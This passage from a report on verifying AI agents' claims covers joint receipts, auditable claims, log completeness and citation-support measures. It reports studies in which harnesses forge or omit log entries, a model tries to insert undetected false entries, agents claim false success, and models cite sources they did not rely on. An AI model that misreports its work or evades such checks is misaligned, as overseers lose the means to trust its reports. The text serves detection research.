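The harness then computes one hash over all of them. In simplified form, with ‖ meaning "joined end to end",

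*D = SHA-256(execution hash ‖ claim hash ‖ claim anchor ‖ hash of the source references ‖ hash of the run and version details)*.

If someone moves the receipt to a different claim, run or document version, at least one input changes, so *D* no longer matches. In the shop example, yesterday's output would carry the details of yesterday's run on version 41, so the mismatch would show.

Hu and colleagues tested the design by swapping one part at a time in valid receipts, in ten different ways with 128 trials each. The joint receipt exposed 1,275 of the 1,280 swaps. They also tested looser designs on several kinds of swap.

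| What the record contains | Claim swapped | Evidence swapped | Receipt from another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation only | 10.9% | 71.1% | 2.3% |
| Log only | 3.1% | 1.6% | 57.8% |
| Citation and separate log | 18.0% | 73.4% | 63.3% |
| Citation and log with a shared run number | 22.7% | 75.8% | 94.5% |
| Joint receipt | 99.2% | 100% | 99.2% |

Stamping the citation and the log with the same run number exposes most receipts from other runs. It barely helps when someone swaps the claim, presumably because every claim in a run shares that number. Detecting a swapped claim depends on anchoring the citation to the claim's exact position. When Hu and colleagues removed the anchor from the joint design, detection of swapped claims fell to 3.1%.

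A joint receipt takes up 1,876 bytes, and checking one takes about half a millisecond. Rerunning the whole task to see whether it produces the same log took 16.88 seconds on average.

None of this shows that the passage supports the claim. In another test, Hu and colleagues made 160 changes to valid receipts. The checks rejected all 144 that damaged the structure, such as a changed quotation or a reordered event. The other 16 left the structure intact but had a misleading claim, and all of them passed because the only test of support was whether at least half of the claim's words appeared in the source. By that rule, a log that reads "not all 312 tests pass" would support the claim "all 312 tests pass", since it contains every word of it.

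On a separate set of 384 claims and passages that people had judged, treating every valid receipt as proof of support meant accepting 93.75% of the unsupported claims. For this reason, Hu and colleagues keep integrity and support as separate results. A user interface that combined them into one green tick would badly mislead people.

The design also assumes that the harness records the agent's work accurately as it happens. The hashes need no secret key, so someone who could replace the log, the receipt and every stored hash together could create a false set in which all the hashes match.

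### Claims that records can settle

Receipts suit a claim about one tool call. Many important claims cover a month of actions, and these are often hard to check because nobody has said what would count as proof. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The records must also be obtainable. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

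For a claim that every action followed a policy, there are three verdicts.

- **Contradicted:** the records establish at least one violation. If the violation is a missing approval, the record of approvals must be complete for the relevant time.
- **Supported:** the records capture every action covered by the claim, and every one of them complies.
- **Undecidable:** anything else. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

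Zhao gives a constructed example in which a firm uses an agent to summarise documents and email them, and states that "a person approves every external email". This statement doesn't specify a period, policy or records. The narrower, auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the email is sent, and the grant must name the recipient and contain the attachment's hash. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient, so nobody has to approve each email separately.

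Three parties write the records. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs every delivery.

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings, which include an approval step | March claim undecidable | Settings show what the agent could do, not what it sent |
| Email 19: the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment | This email complied | Three separate records agree |
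| Email 23: someone confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant for it | March claim contradicted | A confirmation in the chat isn't a grant |
| Email 31: the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | This email undecidable | The approval may have existed |
| The agent's signed log lists three emails, and the gateway lists four | Fourth email undecidable | Someone else may have used the same account |

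For email 23, the agent's log contains a confirmation under an employee's name, which a quick review would probably accept. But the agent's own interface wrote that entry, so it shows only that the interface registered a confirmation from that account. The policy requires a grant from a server that the agent doesn't control. If that server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. This doesn't show that the employee didn't want the email sent, and no record in the case could settle what the employee understood.

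Reporting a violation for email 31 would be a mistake, because the lost log may have contained the approval. The auditor should still report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

A single email can contradict the claim, but supporting it requires accounting for every email in March. Zhao sets three conditions that the evidence must meet before such a claim can be judged "supported".

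Coverage means the evidence rules out unrecorded violations, for instance because every external email must pass through a gateway. Authorisation means an independent record shows that a person approved this action with these details, not just that they clicked "yes" at some point. The auditor has to check completeness separately from integrity, since a log can pass every signature check and still have gaps.

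The shop could use the same method. The claim "All 312 tests pass on version 42" can be audited once the engineer decides whether a skipped test counts as a pass and specifies that the test server writes the record.

### Why a signed log can leave things out

Zhao proves the last condition by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the second, it also sends a third without approval and leaves that one out of its log. The two logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both histories. But the claim "every email had approval" is true in the first history and false in the second. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

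Signatures don't change this. The agent's side signs the entries it chooses to submit, and both logs verify.

Many systems add a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one. Changing an old entry then breaks every later link, provided someone else holds a copy of the latest hash. This protects entries after the harness has written them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which builds this type of log, lists completeness as a non-goal. Its log protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

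Dai and colleagues tested this by giving the harness aider a hash chain over its own record, then making it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out one of the model's replies, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

Careful reading didn't solve the problem either. The researchers changed one item in some copies of the records and left other copies unchanged. Of three language models, the one best at telling the two apart flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the unchanged ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%.

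Dai and colleagues succeeded by keeping a second record outside the harness. One part logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and the other logged every process that started and every file that changed. Software then compared this outside record with the harness's own. Anything only in the outside record was an omission, and anything only in the harness's record was an invention or an alteration. On 84 runs with a model from a new vendor, under rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records.

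The researchers also gave a language model the comparison rules and asked it to insert false entries that would escape notice. All 65 attempts that used newly written text failed. The 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record all succeeded, because the software checked only whether the sentence had ever occurred. A one-line change let each genuine sentence count only once, and all 50 attempts in the next round failed.

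Each of the two logging points can catch false results that the other misses. In another experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a passing one before showing it to the model, so the log of model traffic also recorded the false result. The process log still held the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, and this revealed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

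An outside ledger also has limits. The harness never sends the last tool output of a run back to the model, so the ledger records only an exit code for it. Whoever runs the ledger could also rewrite it. To guard against this, Dai and colleagues fetched the model provider's copies of 708 calls, all of which matched the ledger. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and the researchers blocked every network connection except the one the ledger monitored, so it could not miss any network traffic. An agent with access to a company's real systems would be harder to isolate in this way.

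When a full second record is impractical, an organisation can at least count the events it expects. Brömme defines coverage as *C = M/N*, where *N* is the number of events the rules require and *M* is the number the log contains. Suppose every release at the shop must leave one test run, one approval and four server restarts. If two of the restarts are missing from the log, *C* is 4/6, and someone should look at those two servers.

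*N* has to come from the release rules, not from the log. If the engineer counted only the events in the log, *C* would be 4/4 and the gap would be hidden. Even *C* = 1 covers only the events that somebody thought to require, so it wouldn't reveal an extra command that the agent ran on the customer database.

### Correcting a claim without erasing it

Claims can also turn out to be wrong after someone has checked them. At 14:05 the shop's agent reports that it has deployed version 42. At 14:10 the server status shows that only two of the four servers are running it. Editing the report is the simplest correction, but then nobody can later tell that the first version was wrong, who relied on it, or what changed.

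Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose recording each claim as a separate entry in an append-only log. Each claim has an identifier and links to its evidence, ideally to the exact value the agent used. A checker's verdict is another entry, which links to the claim. When new evidence contradicts an old claim, the system adds a new verdict and, if needed, a corrected claim, without changing the earlier entries.

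In their example, an agent reports in a draft paper that a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 points, but the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. The record contains the experiment log, the draft, and the claim, which is linked to the relevant row of results. It also contains the steps that extracted and checked the claim, and the verdict "unsupported" with both numbers. A reviewer can search for unsupported claims and find this one without reading hundreds of model calls.

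For the shop, the log would keep four entries.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:05 | Claim 7: "Version 42 is deployed", linked to the release command's output |
| 14:10 | Evidence: version numbers from all four servers, two of which show version 41 |
| 14:11 | Verdict on claim 7: contradicted by the 14:10 evidence |
| 14:12 | Claim 8: "Version 42 is running on two of four servers", which replaces claim 7 |

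If another agent had read claim 7 at 14:06, told customers that the double charges were over, and linked that message to claim 7, the engineer could find the message by following the links from claim 7. Editing claim 7 in place would leave the message linked to a report whose content had changed.

Verdicts need the same treatment, because checkers make mistakes and missing records sometimes turn up. If the firm in Zhao's case recovered the lost server log, the auditor could add a new verdict on email 31 next to the old "undecidable". Yin and colleagues haven't measured whether their proposal helps reviewers. The proposal also depends on readers seeing the latest verdict first, since the log keeps every old claim and readers could easily quote one that no longer holds.

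## Measuring whether a cited document supports a claim

Even when receipts and hashes have settled a web page's integrity, someone still has to compare the page with the sentence that cites it.

### From WebGPT to the 2023 audit

*WebGPT* (2021) presented a language model trained with human feedback to answer questions using a web browser. In 2022, Menick and colleagues presented GopherCite, a model that backed its answers with quotations. Both models cited sources, but people had to judge whether the sources supported the answers, which was expensive and hard to repeat.

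The judges also needed a definition of support. Rashkin and colleagues proposed one, "attributable to identified sources", in a paper that circulated before its journal publication in 2023. A claim meets this standard if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to this source, ..." followed by the claim. The source doesn't have to be right, so a claim that accurately repeats an error from a web page still meets the standard.

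*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, April 2023) tested whether citations supported the answers given by four commercial products: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human judges compared each product's answers to 1,450 questions with the cited pages. On average, only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

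Answers that looked more useful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because some engines copied or closely paraphrased web pages. Copied text nearly always matches its source, but it may have little to do with the question. A citation score can therefore mislead unless it is paired with a measure of answer quality.

### Citation recall and citation precision

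*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human judges with software. Its benchmark, ALCE, has two measures of citation quality. These differ from the precision and recall used earlier for work reports, which compared a report with a list of required items.

Let *s* be a sentence and *C* the set of passages it cites. Let *φ(C, s)* be 1 if those passages together support the whole sentence, and 0 otherwise.

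- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and for which *φ(C, s)* = 1.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that do some work. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone, *φ(c, s)* = 0, and the other citations support it without *c*, *φ(C without c, s)* = 1. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has full support and the citation isn't irrelevant.

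Suppose the shop's engineer asks the agent how the payment provider prevents double charges. The provider lets a shop attach a key to each payment request. The agent answers in four sentences with five citations.

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Sentence score | Citation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two requests with the same key count as one payment." | A and B each state this in full | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
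| "The provider keeps each key for 24 hours." | C gives the 24 hours; D is a price list | 1 | C: 1, D: 0 |
| "Keys work for payments and refunds." | E covers payments only | 0 | E: 0 |
| "Most online shops use them." | No citation | 0 | None |

Citation recall is 2/4, or 50%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%.

Citation A is enough, but citation B still scores 1 because it supports the sentence by itself. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because people often cite several sources for an important claim. The price list scores 0 because it adds no support. Citation E also scores 0 because it supports only part of the sentence. If the agent had also cited a page on refunds, the two pages together would have supported the whole sentence, and both citations would have counted.

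On the ALCE benchmark's ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT with five retrieved passages scored 73.6% for citation recall and 72.5% for citation precision. On questions that needed longer explanations, both scores were about 50%. Copying the top search result and citing it gets almost perfect citation scores, so ALCE also measures fluency and correctness.

Gao and colleagues also tried adding citations after the answers were written. ChatGPT answered the factual questions from memory, and software then linked each sentence to the closest match among 100 retrieved passages. The answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, nearly as many as the 40.4% in answers written with access to passages. But citation recall was only 26.7%. Many sentences were correct but didn't resemble any retrieved passage closely enough for the software to find a good match. A current agent could do better by searching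 again. Still, it seems safer for an agent to save the link when it finds a fact than to look for evidence after finishing the report.

### How software decides whether a source supports a claim

ALCE computes *φ* with an entailment model, which is trained on labeled pairs of texts to estimate whether the first text implies the second. A source may be too long for the model, so some checkers split it into windows, score each one against the claim and keep the highest score. The user picks a threshold, often a probability of 0.5, above which a claim counts as supported.

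Small verifiers are models built specifically to compare a claim with a source. Large judges are general language models that receive the claim, the source and a set of rules, then return a verdict, often with a reason. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) describes two small verifiers, MiniCheck and HHEM, as matching large judges at a fraction of the cost.

ALCE's checker matched human judgements 85.1% of the time on whether a sentence had full support, and 77.6% of the time on single citations. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.698 for full support and 0.525 for single citations, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

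Language-model judges score in the same range. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested a method based on GPT-5 mini that sorted 50 sentences into six categories. It matched the human verdict on 76% of them, a kappa of 0.62. Two people labelling the sentences independently reached a kappa of 0.71, so part of the disagreement probably comes from the difficulty of the task.

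A checker becomes less reliable once a system uses it to choose answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each factual question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. In the part that people also judged, the automatic score rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but the human score rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%, so nearly half of the automatic improvement did not appear in the human scores. Checking during writing can still improve citations a lot. *VeriCite* (2025) reports that removing the entailment checks from a system for writing cited answers badly damaged the citations but hardly changed how often the answers were correct.

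When Chaganti moved the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of supported claims changed, but the comparisons between set-ups came out the same way. Comparing two agents under one checker is therefore safer than quoting either agent's score alone.

### Numbers, scope and claims that need several sources

Average agreement of about 80% is a bigger problem because the errors are not random. Checkers are weak on some of the details that work reports depend on.

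Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested numbers largely incidentally in *Cited but Unused*. They gave a model passages containing a fact, usually a date, and recorded its answer. Then they changed the fact in every passage and asked again. A seven-billion-parameter model still gave the original value in 35 cases and cited a passage each time. None of those passages still contained that value, so a checker should have rejected all 35 claims.

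The entailment checker gave these claims a higher average score (0.33) than claims where the model had followed the passages (0.21). Neither it nor three other entailment models separated the two groups better than guessing would. Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That can't be the whole explanation here, because after the edit no passage agreed. A simpler explanation is that the checkers matched the topic but missed the wrong number. For versions, dates and counts, using ordinary software to search the source for the exact value seems a sensible first check.

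Scope errors are harder to catch because most of the words match. The sentence about payments and refunds goes beyond its source by one word. Gao and colleagues' checker has no "partly supported" verdict, so it has to treat that sentence like either a fully supported one or one with an irrelevant citation. Quoting the source exactly doesn't always help. If "Keys last 24 hours" appears under the heading "Test mode", quoting only that line leaves out that it applies to test mode. In two systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined, 3.8% and 6.4% of extracts had lost necessary context this way.

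Some claims need more than one source to support them. For example, a page on payments and a page on refunds can together prove a claim that neither proves alone. A checker may reject such a claim if it judges each citation separately or keeps only the best-scoring window of text. ALCE joins the cited passages before checking, so it can accept the claim.

### Research agents: working links and missing facts

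Research agents search the web repeatedly, then write a long report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. Software extracted each sentence and its citations, fetched the cited pages, and checked whether each link worked. A language model then judged whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the model's verdicts by hand to calibrate the factual check.

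| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who opens a few links and finds pages on the right subject learns very little about whether those pages support the claims. GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links of the models in this table, yet its cited pages supported the facts less than half the time. Newer models may do better.

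A citation failed if the page contradicted the claim or didn't mention it, or if the judge was unsure. A true sentence with the wrong link therefore counts as a failure, so the last column doesn't give the share of true statements.

Onweller and colleagues then changed the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The table shows how often the cited page supported the facts.

| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
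|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The paper reports an average fall of about 42%, which is the mean of a 62-percentage-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that a model with more pages to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one.

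That's plausible, but the scoring may account for some of the fall. The judge compared each sentence with each cited page separately. An agent that has read many pages can combine three of them in one sentence, and all three citations could then fail even though the pages together support the sentence. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the agent meant as its own comment. Repeating the test with the cited pages joined before judging, as ALCE does, would show how much of the fall is real.

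Giving a model more of each source can increase the share of its cited claims that have support, at least for a small model. Chaganti ran a four-billion-parameter model on a laptop and had it write cited briefs on 63 research topics. When the model received 1,500 characters of each source rather than 400, the share of cited claims with support rose from 45% to 58%. When Chaganti gave the model the papers that human authors had cited on the same topic, the share rose from 37% to 58%.

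However, when the model worked from its own search results, it cited only about 40% of the papers on the human authors' lists, no matter how long the extracts it read were. A report's citations can all be accurate even though its most important source is missing, and checking them one by one won't reveal the omission.

### Finding the step where support is lost

Many research agents are teams of agents in which searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the condensed text, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The link between a fact and its source can be lost whenever one agent passes its work to another.

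Hirsch and colleagues checked each member's sentences against the material that member had received, so if the searcher invented a number and the researcher copied it faithfully, the researcher made no error of its own. The method first looks for passages in the input that support the sentence, then checks what happened to their citations. There are four possible errors.

| Error | What happened at this step |
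|---|---|
| Hallucination | The input didn't support the sentence |
| Reliance on uncited input | The sentence needed input that had no citation |
| Uncited output | The input had citations, but the sentence had none |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence kept some of the necessary citations and lost others |

The method starts with the member that wrote a faulty sentence in the final report and works backwards until it finds an error. Hirsch and colleagues applied this method to three open-source systems on 20 research tasks.

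| System | Final sentences with support | Where the errors in the final report began |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator 52.6%, chapter writer 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% |

In AI-Q, about 31% of these errors were hallucinations, and the rest were lost or missing citations. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that didn't contain it.

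In a separate sample of each AI-Q member's work, the researcher made errors in 70.8% of its sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%. Much of what a researcher writes never reaches the final report, which partly explains why fewer errors were traced to researchers. The tracing method also works backward and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a number and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. The 84.7% therefore shows where support was last lost, and some of those cases may also involve earlier errors.

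Members that handled one document at a time had the lowest error rates. AI-Q's searcher made errors in 3.8% of its extracts from single pages, but in 62.0% of the sentences it wrote to summarise all the pages from a search. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had errors in 0.9% of sentences.

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tested two fixes to AI-Q, each on 50 tasks. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to about 70% with either fix, and precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and 91.0% with the instruction. Report quality hardly changed. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so that gain is promising but not certain. The extracts also make checking easier, because someone who doubts a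 sentence can compare it with the original words.

### A source that supports a claim but didn't produce it

Suppose the shop's agent writes that the provider keeps each key for 24 hours and cites a page that gives this figure. The citation supports the claim, but the model may have learned the figure in training and found a matching page afterwards.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model is meant to answer from passages found by a search, but it can instead answer from memory and cite a passage that supports the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as *correct* if the document supports the statement, and as *faithful* if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Comparing a statement with its source can't show whether the citation is faithful, because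 the model could have written the same statement from memory.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, for signs of post-rationalization. They took a few words from one of its answers, added them to a different document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document 57% of the time when it was a relevant one the model hadn't cited before, and 12% of the time when it was a random one. The paper's summary describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, but that figure comes from documents the researchers had altered, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary answers.

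*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller model and compared each result with a run without planted words. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. The model switched citations in this way for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that were trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

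The comparison runs mattered in another version of the test, where the researchers planted words in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, the model had cited every one of those passages. With them, it cited the passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

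Khan and Bhuyan also point out that once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to cite a passage containing the answer. The model has chosen poor evidence, but that doesn't show where its answer came from.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines what happens inside an eight-billion-parameter model when it decides whether to cite a document. Van Dort and Heuss ran the model on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them changed the decision. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected. They conclude that the decision to cite can run alongside the work of answering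 without depending on it. The detailed analysis used one model and very simple questions, so it doesn't show how often this happens in research reports.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) raises the same concern about legal reasoning, where a model can name a real and accurate authority that its verdict doesn't depend on.

### Removing the source, or changing it

The obvious test of reliance is to take the source away and ask again. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, remove each retrieved document in turn and measure how much the answer changes. Let *Δa* be the share of distinct words in the two answers that appear in only one of them, and *Δc* the same share for their citations. The influence of the document is

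*influence = 0.8Δa + 0.2Δc*.

Suppose an answer cites pages A and B. Without page A, the model writes a new answer that cites only B. The two answers share six of their ten distinct words, so *Δa* is 0.4, and one of their two citations, so *Δc* is 0.5. The influence of page A is then 0.42. Each document gets one of four labels, depending on whether its influence reaches a threshold.

| | High influence | Low influence |
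|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| **Not cited** | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

In their worked example, a model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. One of its cited sources had little influence on the output, while seven uncited ones changed it. These results are less striking than they look because the threshold for influence is usually the median for that question, so about half of the documents will count as influential whatever the model does. Rewording the answer also raises the influence score, even if the meaning stays the same.

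The test also takes a lot of computation. With ten documents, it needs eleven runs per question, so Faizan and Alharthi switched it off for their main evaluation of 7,405 questions.

A more basic problem is that an answer can stay the same for several reasons. If the engineer removes the page with the 24-hour figure and the agent still writes "24 hours", it may have remembered the figure or found it on another page, even if it relied on the removed page the first time. Abbas and colleagues measured how well removing passages shows whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

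Changing the source shows more clearly whether the agent used it. If every retrieved page now gives 36 hours and the agent writes "36 hours", it used the pages. If it still writes "24 hours", the figure came from memory. Abbas and colleagues used this swap to label answers across the six models and found that 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. Within one model family, the share tended to be higher in larger models. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for other claims.

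The swap has to replace every copy of the fact. In an early version, Abbas and colleagues left the original date in some page titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory. The size of the change also matters. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the rate was 4.6% when they moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. A model that gives the original date instead of an absurd one may have read the page and rejected its date as implausible. In about a quarter of its answers, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, repeated the false value, gave the true one and objected to the source.

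For most claims in a work report, whether the source supports the claim matters more than whether the agent relied on it. If the engineer opens the provider's page and finds the 24-hour figure, it doesn't much matter whether the agent remembered the figure first. Reliance matters more when the claim is about the agent's own reasoning, such as "I chose this setting because the manual recommends it". It also matters if the agent looks only for pages that support what it already believes, because the engineer sees a supporting page and none of the pages that contradict it.

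The trace provides an easy but partial check. If the agent opened the manual only after choosing the setting, the manual can't be the reason for the choice, but the trace can't show whether a manual opened earlier made any difference. Someone choosing a model could run the swap on a sample of questions in advance, with the harness changing the pages before the model receives them. The result would show how often the model answers without relying on its sources, but not which sentences in a given report came from memory.

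## Checking a work report against logs and results

Most claims in a work report are about the agent's own work, so the evidence for them is in the trace, the final state or both, not on a web page.

### What the trace and the final state can show

Suppose the shop's agent reports, "I ran the full test suite before releasing version 42, and all four servers are now running it." Only the trace can confirm that the tests ran before the release. The claim about the servers concerns their final state, which a "success" message in the trace can't prove.

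Sometimes the trace doesn't contain the deciding fact. *VeriCUA* (2026), which trains checkers for agents that operate a computer through its screen, examines 33 cases in which the recorded steps never show whether the task succeeded, so the checker has to find the right window and look. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checking programs for agent tasks, has a sensible rule for conflicting evidence. If comparing the state before and after the task can settle a requirement, that comparison decides the verdict, and nothing the agent did or said can overturn a failure.

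Whether logs or results matter more depends on the work. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several checkers on 24 investment-banking tasks, where agents produced spreadsheets and slides, and 24 personal tasks, where agents sent messages and made bookings. People had already judged each result against a rubric, a list of criteria that are each met or unmet.

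| Checker | What it inspects | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, personal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | The whole trace, but no files | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Archipelago | Files before and after the task | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Gandalf | Files and live tools, which it searches itself | 9.2% | 5.3% |

Archipelago did well on banking, where most of the evidence was in the finished files, and badly on personal tasks, where a criterion might be whether the agent had sent a message. AutoRubric was weaker when the evidence was in the finished files. Its highest error rate on banking (17.0%) was for visual presentation, because no single tool call shows how a finished slide looks.

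Gandalf is itself an agent that starts after the other agent has finished. It decides which files to open and which checks to run. It works on a temporary copy with read-only tools, so it can't change the work it is grading.

### Judges that believe the report

A language model that reads only the report can't check its claims and has to judge them by their wording. It may still rely on the wording even when it can also read the logs and results.

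Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, where an agent announces that a task is complete but the database shows otherwise. False successes made up 45% of failures in simulated airline customer service and 48% in retail. Advani used five language models as judges to tell false successes from real ones, with five prompts. Most prompts included the full conversation and the tool outputs, and one further test added the correct specification of the task. No judge scored above 0.65 on AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5.

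The judges treated confident language as evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 more complete when the agent's closing message was confident than when it admitted failure. Deleting the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.640, the best in the study.

A method based on simple word statistics did better, scoring about 0.83 after training on labelled examples. But it learns how failing agents tend to write, and rewording honest failure messages to sound confident changed its verdict, or a judge's, in roughly 20–25% of cases. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so current ones may be harder to mislead.

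### How SAURON checks a task

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents SAURON, a checker that searches both the trace and the final state. It grades rubric criteria rather than the sentences of a report, but a claim such as "version 42 passed all 312 tests" could serve as a criterion.

In the running example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. The agent's trace contains 51 events, and the rubric has 30 criteria, including these three.

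| Criterion | Source | What SAURON finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored house-fund goal is $20,000 | Final state | $20,000 | Met |
| The saved Amazon total matches the account data the agent retrieved | Both | $1,147 saved, $1,832.48 retrieved | Unmet |
| The agent looked up the Chase bank account before reporting the total | Trace | The lookup came first | Met |

Someone who read only the saved report would have no reason to doubt the $1,147 figure. The checker can find the error only by comparing that figure with the account data in the trace.

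SAURON works in five steps.

1. A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence, with up to 12 in a group. The Amazon and Chase criteria both depend on the Chase account data, so they can go together. The model also writes a short summary of the task, which guides the search but can't count as evidence.
2. For each group, a larger model called the investigator queries the trace and the final state. The queries have limits, so a search returns at most 20 matches by default, and opening one event returns its first 6,000 characters. The investigator can then ask for a later part of the event or a specific value.
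3. When it finds something relevant, the investigator proposes a claim, together with the type of evidence and its exact location. For the savings goal, the type is a match with a stored value, and the location is the goal's entry in the budget data.
4. A separate verifier fetches whatever is at that location. If the claim is an exact value, software compares the two. If the claim needs interpretation, such as "the report blames the overspending on one-off Amazon purchases", a language model judges it from the claim and the fetched passage alone. The verifier rejects the claim if the passage doesn't support it or the source isn't there, and gives the reason so that the investigator can try again.
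5. The investigator proposes a verdict on each criterion and names the verified claims behind it. SAURON accepts the verdict only if those claims are enough. For a criterion about "every" subscription, they have to cover all the subscriptions.

In the fourth step, the model that checks the passage hasn't seen the investigator's earlier reasoning and has only one narrow question to answer. This is because a model that has spent twenty turns building a case may read more into a passage than is there.

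SAURON saves the supporting claims and their locations with each verdict, so a person can inspect them later. If the investigator runs out of time or queries, the criterion counts as unmet, with a note that evidence is missing. Zhao's three-verdict scheme is better here because it separates "undecidable" from "contradicted".

### How accurate it is

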